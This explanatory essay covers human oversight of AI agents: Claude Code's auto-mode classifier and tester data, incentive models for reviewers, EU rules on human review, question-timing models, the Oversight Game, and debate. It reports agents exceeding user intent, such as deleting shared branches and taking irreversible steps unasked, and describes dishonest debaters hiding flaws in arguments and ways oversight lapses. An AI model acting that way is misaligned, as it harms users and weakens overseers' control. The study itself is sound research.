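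The classifier must judge whether the user has authorised an action, not whether the action would help. Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (abandoned versions of the code), and the agent starts deleting branches on a server that colleagues share. The classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from the staff's everyday work. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

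Those misses are failures of permission more than of knowledge, because auto mode replaces the request for permission with a guess based on earlier messages. A user who deliberately turns on auto mode has delegated that guess. It is less clear that a user has done so if auto mode is the default and they never change it.

### The test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans from 14 August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the evidence for the change. An outside research firm hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful.

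The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also counted the cases in which only one of the two stopped the command, so readers can reconstruct the full comparison.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

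If these testers had reviewed everything that the classifier allowed, they would have stopped 6 more commands, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A second reviewer is most useful for catching what the first one misses, but the testers refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. This may be because the same commands looked harmless to both.

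People also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The testers worked in an artificial environment where a dangerous command threatened nothing of their own, so a programmer guarding a company's live database might read more carefully than they did. A catch rate is also hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, since a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command. The 0.4% from March suggests that the classifier isn't refusing everything, but that figure comes from different data.

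Anthropic found a similar pattern when it compared real sessions. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the sample excluded unflagged sessions.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he points out that auto mode's classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Someone who reads every command may be safer without auto mode. In March, Anthropic called auto mode arguably a step backwards for such users, and in August it still recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

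Few users seem to work that way. By June 2026, 62% had at some point switched off all checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Without the classifier, these users would realistically have had no review.

In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on the same kinds of plan. But according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, no setting in Claude Code automatically approves the agent's questions to the user, so the agent still has to ask the user, for example, which of two designs they prefer.

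### Plans get more attention than commands

By August, users were rejecting only 3% of individual permission prompts, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval before starting work. Evidently, the same people who clicked through commands did have opinions about what the agent should do.

The 39% doesn't measure how often people catch mistakes. A user may reject a good plan because seeing it written out changed their mind, and people who ask for plans may be unusually attentive. In either case, the user still adds something the agent lacked. Reviewing a plan involves judging whether it fits the user's goals and priorities, which the user knows best, while reviewing a single command is mostly a technical matter of working out what it will do.

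Plans take longer to read than permission prompts, but users reject them 13 times as often. A user can therefore spend 13 times as long on each plan and still raise as many objections per hour. Each objection to a plan should also matter more, because it can redirect hours of work instead of stopping one command. Deciding when to ask a busy person to review a plan is a separate scheduling problem.

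Even with a plan, an agent may come to a dangerous command that wasn't in the plan, so some companies also review the finished work before it takes effect. That review can become a burden too. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), *InfoQ* reported that the payments company Stripe has a system that produces more than 1,300 proposed code changes a week. At 20 minutes each, reading them would take about 433 hours a week, or the full working time of 11 people.

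### Why rare errors make attention expensive

Approving a command without reading it can be a sensible response to prompts that are nearly always harmless. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School worked out what this means for employers in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) state the result in a more general form that is easy to follow.

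An AI gets a task wrong with probability p. An employee reviews the output with effort e, between 0 and 1, and finds and corrects an error with probability e. In the simplest version, the effort is equivalent to a loss of ½e² for the employee. The firm can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus R whenever the finished task is correct. A little more effort raises the expected bonus at the rate Rp and adds to the burden at the rate e, so the employee stops at

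e = Rp

A firm that wants its reviewer to catch eight errors in ten therefore has to offer R = 0.8/p.

| AI's error rate | Bonus per correct task | Errors caught per 1,000 tasks | Harm per error at which the bonus pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 80 | 98 |
| 1% | 80 | 8 | 9,980 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 0.8 | about 1,000,000 |

The reviewer's effort is the same in every row, equivalent to a loss of only 0.32 per task. The bonus has to grow because the reviewer would collect nearly all of it without looking, as when the AI is right 999 times in 1,000.

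In the bottom row, a firm that could see effort and pay for it directly would gain from review whenever an error did more than 400 of harm. A firm that can pay only for results gains only if the harm reaches a million. Between those two figures, review would be worth the reviewer's effort, but the firm does better without it. The cost of asking here includes what the firm must pay to make the reviewer care about the answer, and that payment rises as the AI improves, even if reading takes no longer.

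According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm might respond by relying on the AI and accepting occasional failures, delaying adoption, or even preferring a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

The paradox depends on pay never falling below zero. A fine of 800 for each error that got through would produce the same effort. An error would get through only once in 5,000 tasks, so the average fine would be 0.16 per task. But the fine would be 2,500 times what the effort of one review is worth, and few employers could collect it.

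Yin and colleagues prove that every scheme based only on the accuracy of the finished tasks has this problem, including spot checks and bonuses for a high average score. But the lower limit they prove for pay under such schemes is less severe. For an employee who doesn't mind risk, it grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so it triples between the top and bottom rows while the simple bonus grows a hundredfold. A better contract might therefore be much cheaper, but the pay would still have to rise without limit as errors disappeared.

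The model concerns employees, but a programmer working alone on a private project bears the whole loss from a bad command, so paying little attention to rare, minor errors may be the right choice for them. Inattention becomes a problem when the harm falls on someone else, such as an employer or the customers whose data the agent can delete.

It may also explain part of the decline during the test sessions. Suppose a tester begins by expecting one dangerous command in 20, with about as much confidence as 20 earlier prompts would justify. After 50 harmless prompts, the tester should expect one in 70. If effort is proportional to the expected error rate, as in the formula, detection falls by a factor of 3.5, close to the observed drop from 17% to 5%. Tiredness alone could produce the same drop, and we can't tell the two apart from the published figures. A break would help a tired reviewer, but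 it wouldn't give a reviewer any reason to expect more errors.

### Making review worth the effort

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to plant errors. Suppose the firm makes the AI give a wrong answer on one task in 20, chosen at random, and pays the reviewer a bonus of 16 for correcting each one. The reviewer's best effort is then 0.05 × 16 = 0.8. The firm pays an average of 0.64 per task, however reliable the AI is otherwise, compared with 800 in the bottom row of the table. Anthropic's testers also saw a planted error, but it was used to measure their attention, not to reward it.

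Planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to look only for the fakes. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes. But they assume that a reviewer who makes full effort finds every error, which is reasonable for labelling survey answers and much less so for an agent that knows far more than its reviewer. Planting errors can keep reviewers attentive, but it can't give them the knowledge to recognize the agent's mistakes.

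Easier checking also helps. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports Cachon's view that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* goes further, arguing that checking has to take less effort than uncritical acceptance, and that telling reviewers to be more careful treats attention as a personality trait. In the bonus model, an interface that halves the effort of review also halves the bonus. If the AI then makes half as many errors, the bonus doubles back to its original size, so the interface would have to keep improving as fast as the AI to stop the bonus from growing.

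The firm can save more if people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. Suppose it makes errors in 1% of tasks, but all the errors fall within a recognisable 5% of tasks, where it is wrong one time in five. The firm can leave the other tasks unreviewed and offer a bonus of 4 on the risky ones. That averages about 0.19 per task across all tasks, compared with 80 if the errors could be anywhere. For the same reason, it is better to have people review plans than commands. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands needed changing, the bonus for a careful review would be about 2 for a plan and 27 for a command.

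### Workers who decide whether to check

Many firms give employees an AI tool and judge the results, without paying anyone specifically to review. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who chooses both how many tasks to hand to the AI and how closely to check them.

In their standard example, the employee gets 75% of tasks right and the AI 65%. Success rather than failure is worth 14 to the employee and 26 to the firm. Checking with effort s, which is also its cost to the employee, reveals an error with probability

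1 − 1/(1 + 2αs)

where α measures the employee's skill at checking. An employee who finds an error redoes the task.

The employee ends up doing everything by hand, delegating everything with checks, or delegating everything without them. The employee never mixes these, because if delegating one task is worthwhile, so is delegating the next. A small change in checking skill, α, can therefore change how every task is done. If doing a task by hand takes effort worth 1, raising α from 0.35 to 0.36 moves the employee from delegating nothing to delegating everything and catching about 35% of the AI's errors. The success rate falls from 75% to 74%, so in this case slightly better checking skills leave the firm slightly worse off.

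Improving an AI can make results worse. An employee with α = 0.1 works by hand when the AI gets 65% of tasks right. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating lowers the value of the employee's results by 14 × 0.05 = 0.7 but saves effort worth 1, so the employee delegates everything, checks nothing, and succeeds in only 70% of tasks.

That loss disappears once the AI is as accurate as the employee, but the employee's interest still differs from the firm's. With the same numbers, a skilled checker with α = 1 stops checking when the AI is right about 95% of the time. The firm, which has more at stake and bears only 30% of the effort in this example, would want some checking until the AI is right about 99% of the time. Between those two levels of accuracy, employees approve work that the firm would want them to examine, even if they judge the AI correctly and aren't tired.

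The firm could raise the employee's stake in success, but it would have to raise it from 14 to 68 to keep the skilled checker looking at all when the AI is right 99% of the time. Even 68 may be too low, because Huang and colleagues assume in their basic model that an employee who finds an error is as likely to succeed at that task as at any other. If the AI fails mainly on the hardest tasks, checking is worth less to everyone.

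### When the law requires a human

Some organisations can't drop human review when its benefits no longer justify the effort. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

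Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but they can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

Neither article would normally cover a coding agent's commands, and Article 14 mostly requires that people be able to intervene, not that they sign off on every output. But a sign-off is an easy way for an organisation to show that a person took part, and the law doesn't shorten the time that person needs to reach an informed view.

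If a lender's system makes 1,000 decisions a day, one reviewer working eight hours has 29 seconds for each. Spending ten minutes on each would take 21 reviewers. Either way, every file gets signed, so a lender that cares only about the signature will hire one reviewer. Wharton warns that mandatory human review can create an illusion of control if firms don't also rethink pay and accountability. In a February study, Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the testers' approval of 86% of the dangerous commands supports it.

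Defenders of compulsory review can reply that a formality doesn't satisfy the law. The EU's data-protection authorities say in their guidance on Article 22 that a token gesture isn't enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) likewise treats oversight as something organisations have to design. It argues that agents will always need human oversight because errors can arise whenever a system turns a goal into a plan and a plan into actions. It also argues that these errors are harder to notice the more smoothly the system runs.

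The economic models partly support this reply. A firm can pay a fine that would ruin an employee, so a regulator can give the firm a strong reason to care about rare errors. The firm still has to make its reviewers care about them too, which it could do by planting fictitious applications with known errors. This works only if the regulator checks how many errors the reviewers find instead of counting signatures.

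A person may also be owed a human decision even if it doesn't improve accuracy. Someone who has lost a loan or a job to an automated system may want a human to listen to their account and answer for the outcome, even if that human is no better at predicting who will repay. As with permission, the obligation remains even when reviewers catch few errors. But a reviewer can't listen to someone's account in 29 seconds, so the obligation is a reason to give reviewers more time rather than to require more signatures.

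The right to contest a decision can provide that time, because it directs attention to the cases most likely to be wrong. If the lender gets 1% of its 1,000 decisions wrong, 10 applicants have good reason to object. Suppose 20 applicants object and 5 of them are right. One reviewer then has 24 minutes for each objection, and good reason to read the files closely, since a quarter of them contain an error. The other five wrong decisions will stand, perhaps because those applicants never learned enough to know that the decisions were wrong.

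## Rules for when an agent should interrupt a busy person

A reviewer can properly read 20 objections a day but not 1,000 files, so it matters which cases they are sent. A person's attention for an agent's questions is limited in the same way. Wang and colleagues worked out how several agents should ration their questions when they all depend on one person.

In the main example, a manager has several purchases under way, each with its own agent. Each agent lacks one requirement, such as the latest acceptable delivery date, which may be in the records of earlier orders. In each period, an agent can either search the records once or do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the requirement, such as comparing prices. It can also send the manager a question and keep working while it waits. In each period, the manager is free with probability a and, if free, answers at most one question.

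The model has four costs:

- w for every period in which a task is unfinished
- c for every search
- κ for every question sent, because the notification interrupts the manager
- η for every answer, because answering takes the manager's time

Let p be the probability that the records contain the requirement, and α the chance that a single search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

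q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the probability that the next search finds the requirement is 0.30 at first, 0.21 after one failure and 0.14 after two. It falls because each failure makes it less likely that the requirement is in the records at all. After two failures, the probability that it is there has dropped from 0.60 to 0.27.

### When to search and when to ask

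Consider an agent that has finished all its other work. If it has already sent its question and the manager is busy, another search is worthwhile when

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

A successful search spares the manager from answering and avoids an average wait of 1/a periods. With w = η = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the total saving is 3, so the agent should keep searching until it succeeds or has failed five times.

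An agent that hasn't yet sent its question can also avoid κ, so how long it should search first depends on how bad an interruption is. With the same numbers, it should ask at once if κ is 1.5 or less, after one failure if κ is 3, and after three failures if κ is 8. Even if an interruption is as bad as 60 periods of delay, the agent should ask after six failures. It never acts on a guess in this model, so it can't finish without the requirement. A high κ therefore postpones questions but doesn't eliminate them, unlike in the off-switch game, where the robot could act without asking.

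An agent with other work to do should often ask sooner. Suppose w = κ = η = 1, a = 0.5, c = 0.1 and p = 0.5, and one search shows whether the records contain the requirement. The table gives the average total cost. "Ask first" means the agent sends its question immediately and searches only if the manager is busy.

| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

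An agent with no other work would be idle if it didn't search. If it has other work, searching delays that work, but the manager can answer while the agent continues working. The extra unit of work therefore raises the chance that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%.

Asking first is the better choice in the bottom row only because the agent can withdraw its question if a search succeeds. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions is a poor measure of how well agents use a person's time. But their total doesn't show how much of the burden moves to the manager. Compared with searching first, asking first reduces the part of the total due to delay and searches by 0.80 and raises the manager's part, due to interruptions and answers, from 1.00 to 1.75, so the total falls by 0.05.

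### Several agents and one person

Wang and colleagues prove that if a manager answers the question with the highest score first, no score based on one task at a time always gives the right order. In their example, the manager is always available, and one search is again enough to check the records.

| Purchase | Cost of delay per period | Chance that the records contain the requirement |
|---|---|---|
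| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the manager should answer A, which is more urgent, while B's agent searches. If C is waiting too, the manager should answer B first, even though nothing about A or B has changed. A's agent will probably find its own answer, which leaves the manager free for C in the next period.

The exact solution takes too long to compute for more than a few tasks, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It calculates the exact cost of each task alone and of each pair of tasks that share the person. A pair's cost minus the two separate costs is the extra cost of sharing. For example, suppose two agents can do nothing but wait for a manager who is free half the time, and their delay costs are 4 and 1 per period. The less urgent task waits two extra periods, so the extra cost is 2. The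 policy estimates future costs by adding up the separate costs and the extra costs for all pairs, and in each period it chooses the plan with the lowest estimated total.

On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this policy's cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above it at worst. Its cost was 18% lower than that of always asking the most urgent question, 29% lower than that of searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than that of asking in random order. Once no search can succeed, its cost is provably at most twice the optimum.

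Agents can get most of that saving without coordinating. When each agent weighed only its own costs, the average was just 1.2% above the optimum. Coordination helps more as more agents compete for the same person, and it saved 12% with 48 tasks.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-6.1 Sol carry out sets of four purchases with a scripted manager. In one setting, the manager was free a quarter of the time, an answer cost 0.5, a search cost 1.5, and the first search succeeded 24% of the time. A successful search saves an agent the average wait of 4 plus the 0.5 for an answer. An agent that considers only itself therefore expects to save 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08 by searching, which is less than the search costs, so it asks instead. But if a second agent is also waiting for the manager, a successful search saves that agent an average wait of 4 as well, raising the expected saving to 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04,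 which is more than the search costs. The coordinated agents searched more and asked 3.0 questions per set instead of 4.0. Their costs were 11% lower on average, but the difference varied widely between sets, and there were only ten.

### When records replace the person

In this model, agents ask the manager fewer questions as search improves. If agents search first and one search is enough, the manager answers half the questions at p = 0.5 but only one in ten at p = 0.9. Similarly, the robot in the off-switch game bypassed its principal when studying a person's past choices was easier than asking.

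The effect is milder here. A more capable agent can search faster and miss less, but it can't find what nobody wrote down. With p = 0.6, the manager still has to answer at least 40% of the questions. Bypassing the manager also does no harm in the model, which assumes that whatever a search finds is correct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real records can be outdated. An old order may show that the manager once accepted a six-week delivery, but not that they would accept it now or that the agent may assume so.

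### The Oversight Game

Wang and colleagues assume a central controller that knows all the costs and probabilities. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an agent and a human instead learn from experience when to consult. At each step, a trained AI system proposes an action. The agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses at the same time whether to trust or oversee. The action goes ahead unless the agent asks and the human oversees, in which case the human can replace it or shut the system down.

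Overman and Bayati prove that if the agent gains by acting instead of asking in some situation, this change can't make the human worse off. The proof needs three conditions:

- The game has a *potential*, a single function that changes by exactly as much as either side's payoff when that side alone changes its behaviour.
- Apart from the potential, the human never benefits from being asked. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption.
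- The agent's behaviour in all other situations and the human's behaviour everywhere stay the same.

Suppose the agent gains 3 by acting instead of asking. The potential rises by 3, and so does the human's payoff, unless being asked was itself worth something to the human. If the questions kept the human informed, or the human was owed a say, losing them might subtract 5, leaving the human 2 worse off. The ask-burden assumption rules out such cases, so the guarantee covers questions that improve the result, but not requests for permission that a person is owed regardless of the result.

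The simplest way to meet the conditions is to give the human and the agent the same reward. The theorem is then almost trivial, because whatever benefits one benefits the other. Overman and Bayati also consider a version with different rewards, in which the human can only allow the action or shut the system down. This version requires the action's outcome to be worth at least as much to the human as to the agent, and their proof assumes the potential exists.

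If the rewards are only approximately shared, the guarantee weakens quickly. Suppose each side's reward differs from a common one by at most 0.1 per step, and each step counts 1% less than the one before. The human could then lose up to 40 units of reward when the agent stops asking.

### Both sides can settle into silence

The guarantee compares acting with asking, given what the human does, so it can hold while things go badly. In one of Overman and Bayati's experiments, an agent crosses a grid that contains lava. Stepping into lava costs 50, and asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each. If the proposed step leads into lava, the shared payoff for that step, leaving aside a small charge for time, is as follows:

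| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The outcome is far better when the agent asks and the human oversees than under any other combination. But if the human always trusts the agent instead of overseeing it, the agent saves 0.1 by not asking, and if the agent never asks, the human saves 0.1 by not overseeing. Once both have stopped, neither can improve the outcome alone, so they can continue this way indefinitely. The theorem still holds, because an agent that stops asking an inattentive human does save the human 0.1.

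Overman and Bayati prove that if any safe arrangement exists, there is a safe one that needs the least oversight, and neither the agent nor its overseer can improve on it alone without giving up safety. They don't prove that the two sides will learn this arrangement, but in their experiments the two sides did. They trained the grid agent before adding three patches of lava, so its usual route ran through all of them. After practice with an overseer, it stopped entering lava, and each side intervened in about 28% of steps, down from about half.

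The other experiment used 144 office and household tasks with vague instructions. In one, a user asks an assistant to unlock a smart lock for everyone invited to a party, without saying which emails count as invitations or when access should end. Never asking scores −32 on average in this task, and asking at every step scores about −18, because each question with oversight lowers the score by 6. Training raised the share of risky steps at which the agent asked from around 85% to about 99%, and reduced the share of safe steps at which it asked from 40–50% to 4%. A second copy of the same language model played the human, so the experiment doesn't show how a tired or distracted person would respond.

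### A human who cannot judge the action

The human on the grid doesn't know the best route but always recognises lava. In the office tasks, asking and overseeing together always prevented the harm. Suppose instead that the overseer recognises only a fraction d of dangerous actions, and a proposed action is dangerous with probability r. With the grid's values, a question followed by oversight has an expected benefit of 50 × r × d and a communication cost of 0.2.

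| Chance that the action is dangerous | Share of dangerous actions the human must recognise |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 1% | 40% |
| 0.4% | 100% |

Below 0.4%, even a perfect overseer isn't worth asking at these prices.

If the human recognises nothing, the guarantee still holds but is empty. Asking is then only a burden, so the agent stops asking, and the human is no worse off than with useless oversight. If nobody can catch the dangerous actions, a safe arrangement may not exist, so the result about safe arrangements no longer applies.

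Another problem arises when people can't recognise a harm even afterwards, because the shared reward relies on them to specify which actions are unsafe. If they leave out a harmful action because they don't understand it, the agent receives no penalty for taking it, and training teaches both the agent and the human to avoid the 0.2 deduction for communicating.

### Who pays and who decides

Wang and colleagues' controller decides which questions to send and which one the manager answers next. It minimises a single total in which the manager's time and the agents' delays count equally, so it can recommend a large extra burden on the manager in return for a slightly larger saving elsewhere. The manager can influence this trade-off only by setting κ and η themselves. A manager who hates interruptions could raise κ to get fewer questions, but the work would go more slowly.

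In the Oversight Game, the human's decision to oversee can change the agent's action only if the agent has chosen to ask. Each question lowers both sides' rewards by an amount the designer chooses, but in the version where the human can only shut the system down, it lowers only the human's reward. There, even without a penalty for asking, an agent that expects to benefit from its action never gains by asking, because asking can only add a risk of being stopped.

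### What people want to be asked about

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents handled delegated work, and found 6,623. In 4.2% of these, an agent had taken a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and in 7.5% it had gone beyond the task. Only 1.2% were about needless questions. The posts come mostly from programmers, and because people write about what upsets them, the percentages don't show how common each problem is.

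The researchers therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users, with 14 to 17 of them rating each of 23 kinds of failure. The users gave needless questions a severity of 1.9 out of 5, among the lowest ratings, but considered failing to ask both serious and hard to notice. People who adjust their own agents are likely to cut questions too far, because they see every unnecessary question but may discover a missing one only after the damage is done, if at all.

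One participant told the agent not to write code until they had agreed on the scope, and to get approval before expanding the task. Mittal and colleagues similarly suggest that agents should alert people to changes to what they agreed, instead of seeking approval for each action. This fits the behaviour of Claude Code users, who reject plans far more often than commands.

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, asks where limited review does the most good. In his model, the largest share of review should go to tasks that the agent gets right about 75% of the time. Reviewers find few errors when the agent is nearly always right, and have to redo most of the work when it is usually wrong. But the formula doesn't account for the stakes, so a task that the agent gets right 99% of the time receives about 30% of the maximum share, whether it involves renaming a file or deleting a customer database.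 The complaints on Reddit suggest that people want to be asked before an agent deletes a database, even if the agent is rarely wrong.

Azevedo also warns against reducing questions just because the results look good. Suppose an agent is right 67% of the time on its own, and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors. The finished work is then right 90% of the time. A principal who sees only the finished work may decide that the agent no longer needs review, and accuracy will drop back to 67%. Azevedo recommends recording the quality of the work both before and after correction. He tested the theory only in simulations and on a reconstructed software project.

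### Do language models ask at the right moments?

In Wang and colleagues' model, the agent already knows that something is missing. Real agents have to notice the gap first, and then ask before they have built too much on a wrong assumption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured how the value of an answer changes over time. The researchers removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at a chosen point while the agent worked. On one set of tool-use tasks, the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeded was as follows:

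| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% of the task | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| An input, such as a data source | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

An agent that doesn't know the goal should ask immediately, because almost all of its work depends on the answer. It can wait longer to ask for a missing input, partly because it may find the input itself. But agents that were told the right input near the end did worse than agents that were never told, presumably because they had too little time left to rebuild their work.

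In a separate test on simulated office work, three models from late 2025 could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If answers lose value as quickly in this test as in the table, most questions about goals came too late to help much.

Newer models still have trouble choosing what to ask. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, with some facts missing or out of date. Only some of these facts would change the best plan, though the others were worded similarly. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't. Their initial plans were unworkable in 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts from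 the start. Anthropic's finding that Claude Code asks more often on complex tasks is therefore only partly reassuring, since the extra questions may not be about the facts that matter.

More reasoning doesn't solve this. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that models that reason at length before answering write better code from complete instructions but don't ask substantially better questions about incomplete ones. Telling models to watch for ambiguity helps somewhat. In *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), this raised ten models' average score for detecting ambiguity from 45% to 65%, but the share of correct final answers rose only from 29% to 34%. To answer correctly, the models also had to ask a question that resolved the ambiguity and then use the reply.

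By default, models tend to ask too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one test in which ten models all showed this bias, which grew as conversations went on, and another in which agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting could also push models to the opposite extreme of asking about every request. To fix this, they train a model with two rewards. One depends on whether the model asks when a request is ambiguous, and the other on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. The second reward is close to the value of asking, measured after the reply arrives.

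These tests reveal little about how much questions disrupt a busy person, because the user is usually a program that replies at once. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), for instance, people removed three to five facts from each task, and a tool returns a missing fact only when the agent's question directly targets it. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol plays the user. An agent that asks good questions could do well on such tests even if it would interrupt a real manager during meetings.

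## Debate: letting machines argue so that a person reads little

Asking at the right moment makes a question less disruptive, but an agent that has read two hundred files still has to brief its principal before asking whether to restructure a database. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to shorten the briefing. Two AI systems argue about the answer, and a person judges only the final point they reach.

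In the debate game, two agents called Alice and Bob each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and an agent that drops its line of argument to start another one loses. In one example, the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now has one fact to check and hasn't had to read a list of beaches or a comparison of the weather.

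The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, honesty is the best strategy, and agents that practise against each other should learn it.

### One path through a million claims

Suppose the case for restructuring the database rests on ten sub-claims, each of these rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. The bottom level has a million claims. Checking them all at a minute each would take a person more than eight working years.

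In a debate, Alice states the ten sub-claims and Bob picks the one he thinks is false. Alice defends it with ten more, Bob picks again, and after six choices they reach a single claim that the judge can check in a minute. Bob wins if Alice's case fails because of one false claim at the bottom, since he can lead the judge to it, but if everything she says is true, she wins whichever claims he picks. Even if the judge reads all ten sub-claims at every level to make sure that they support the claim above, that is only 60 claims.

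The judge gains a reason to trust the answer but learns little about the database. In the original proposal, the judge may not even hear about the decision. People judge debates during training, and a model trained to predict their verdicts can stand in for them most of the time. After training, the agent just gives its answer. This training may make the answer more reliable, but the agent still hasn't consulted its principal. To do that, it would have to hold the debate before acting and let the principal settle the last point.

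### How much a weak judge can settle

Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a fast computer program, whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, the judge can answer questions that are easy to solve. If a machine proposes an answer, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are easy to check. If two machines argue perfectly over enough rounds, it can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

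Suppose, for example, that Alice says there are 78,499 primes below a million, one too many. When Bob disputes this, she has to say how many there are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong figure, and they repeat the process on that half. After about 20 halvings, Alice's false claim is about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. For a range up to a trillion, 40 halvings are enough.

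Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When an honest player and a liar each revealed three pixels to support their answer, the honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if the liar could change its answer.

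The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is always right about the final point. Most later work tries to relax the first assumption.

### When the honest side can't find the flaw

Bob may know that Alice's conclusion is wrong without knowing which of her million claims is false. If only one is false and he has to guess, he has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020. A dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument that would take an honest opponent impossibly long to refute.

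*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because both the judge and the honest debater need only moderate computing power, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited power. If an AI system drafts a legal contract this way, a person judges only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is.

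Debate works only if a complete argument exists and is short enough to write down. A coding agent, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of its program works. The debaters must also be able to predict how a person would judge each step.

The protocol needs many more human judgements when people disagree about a step. In one example, Alice reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes a study because she expects three quarters of people to find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters examine that study, and Alice wins only if the share who see the flaw is very close to three quarters, because tiny errors at thousands of steps could add up to a false conclusion.

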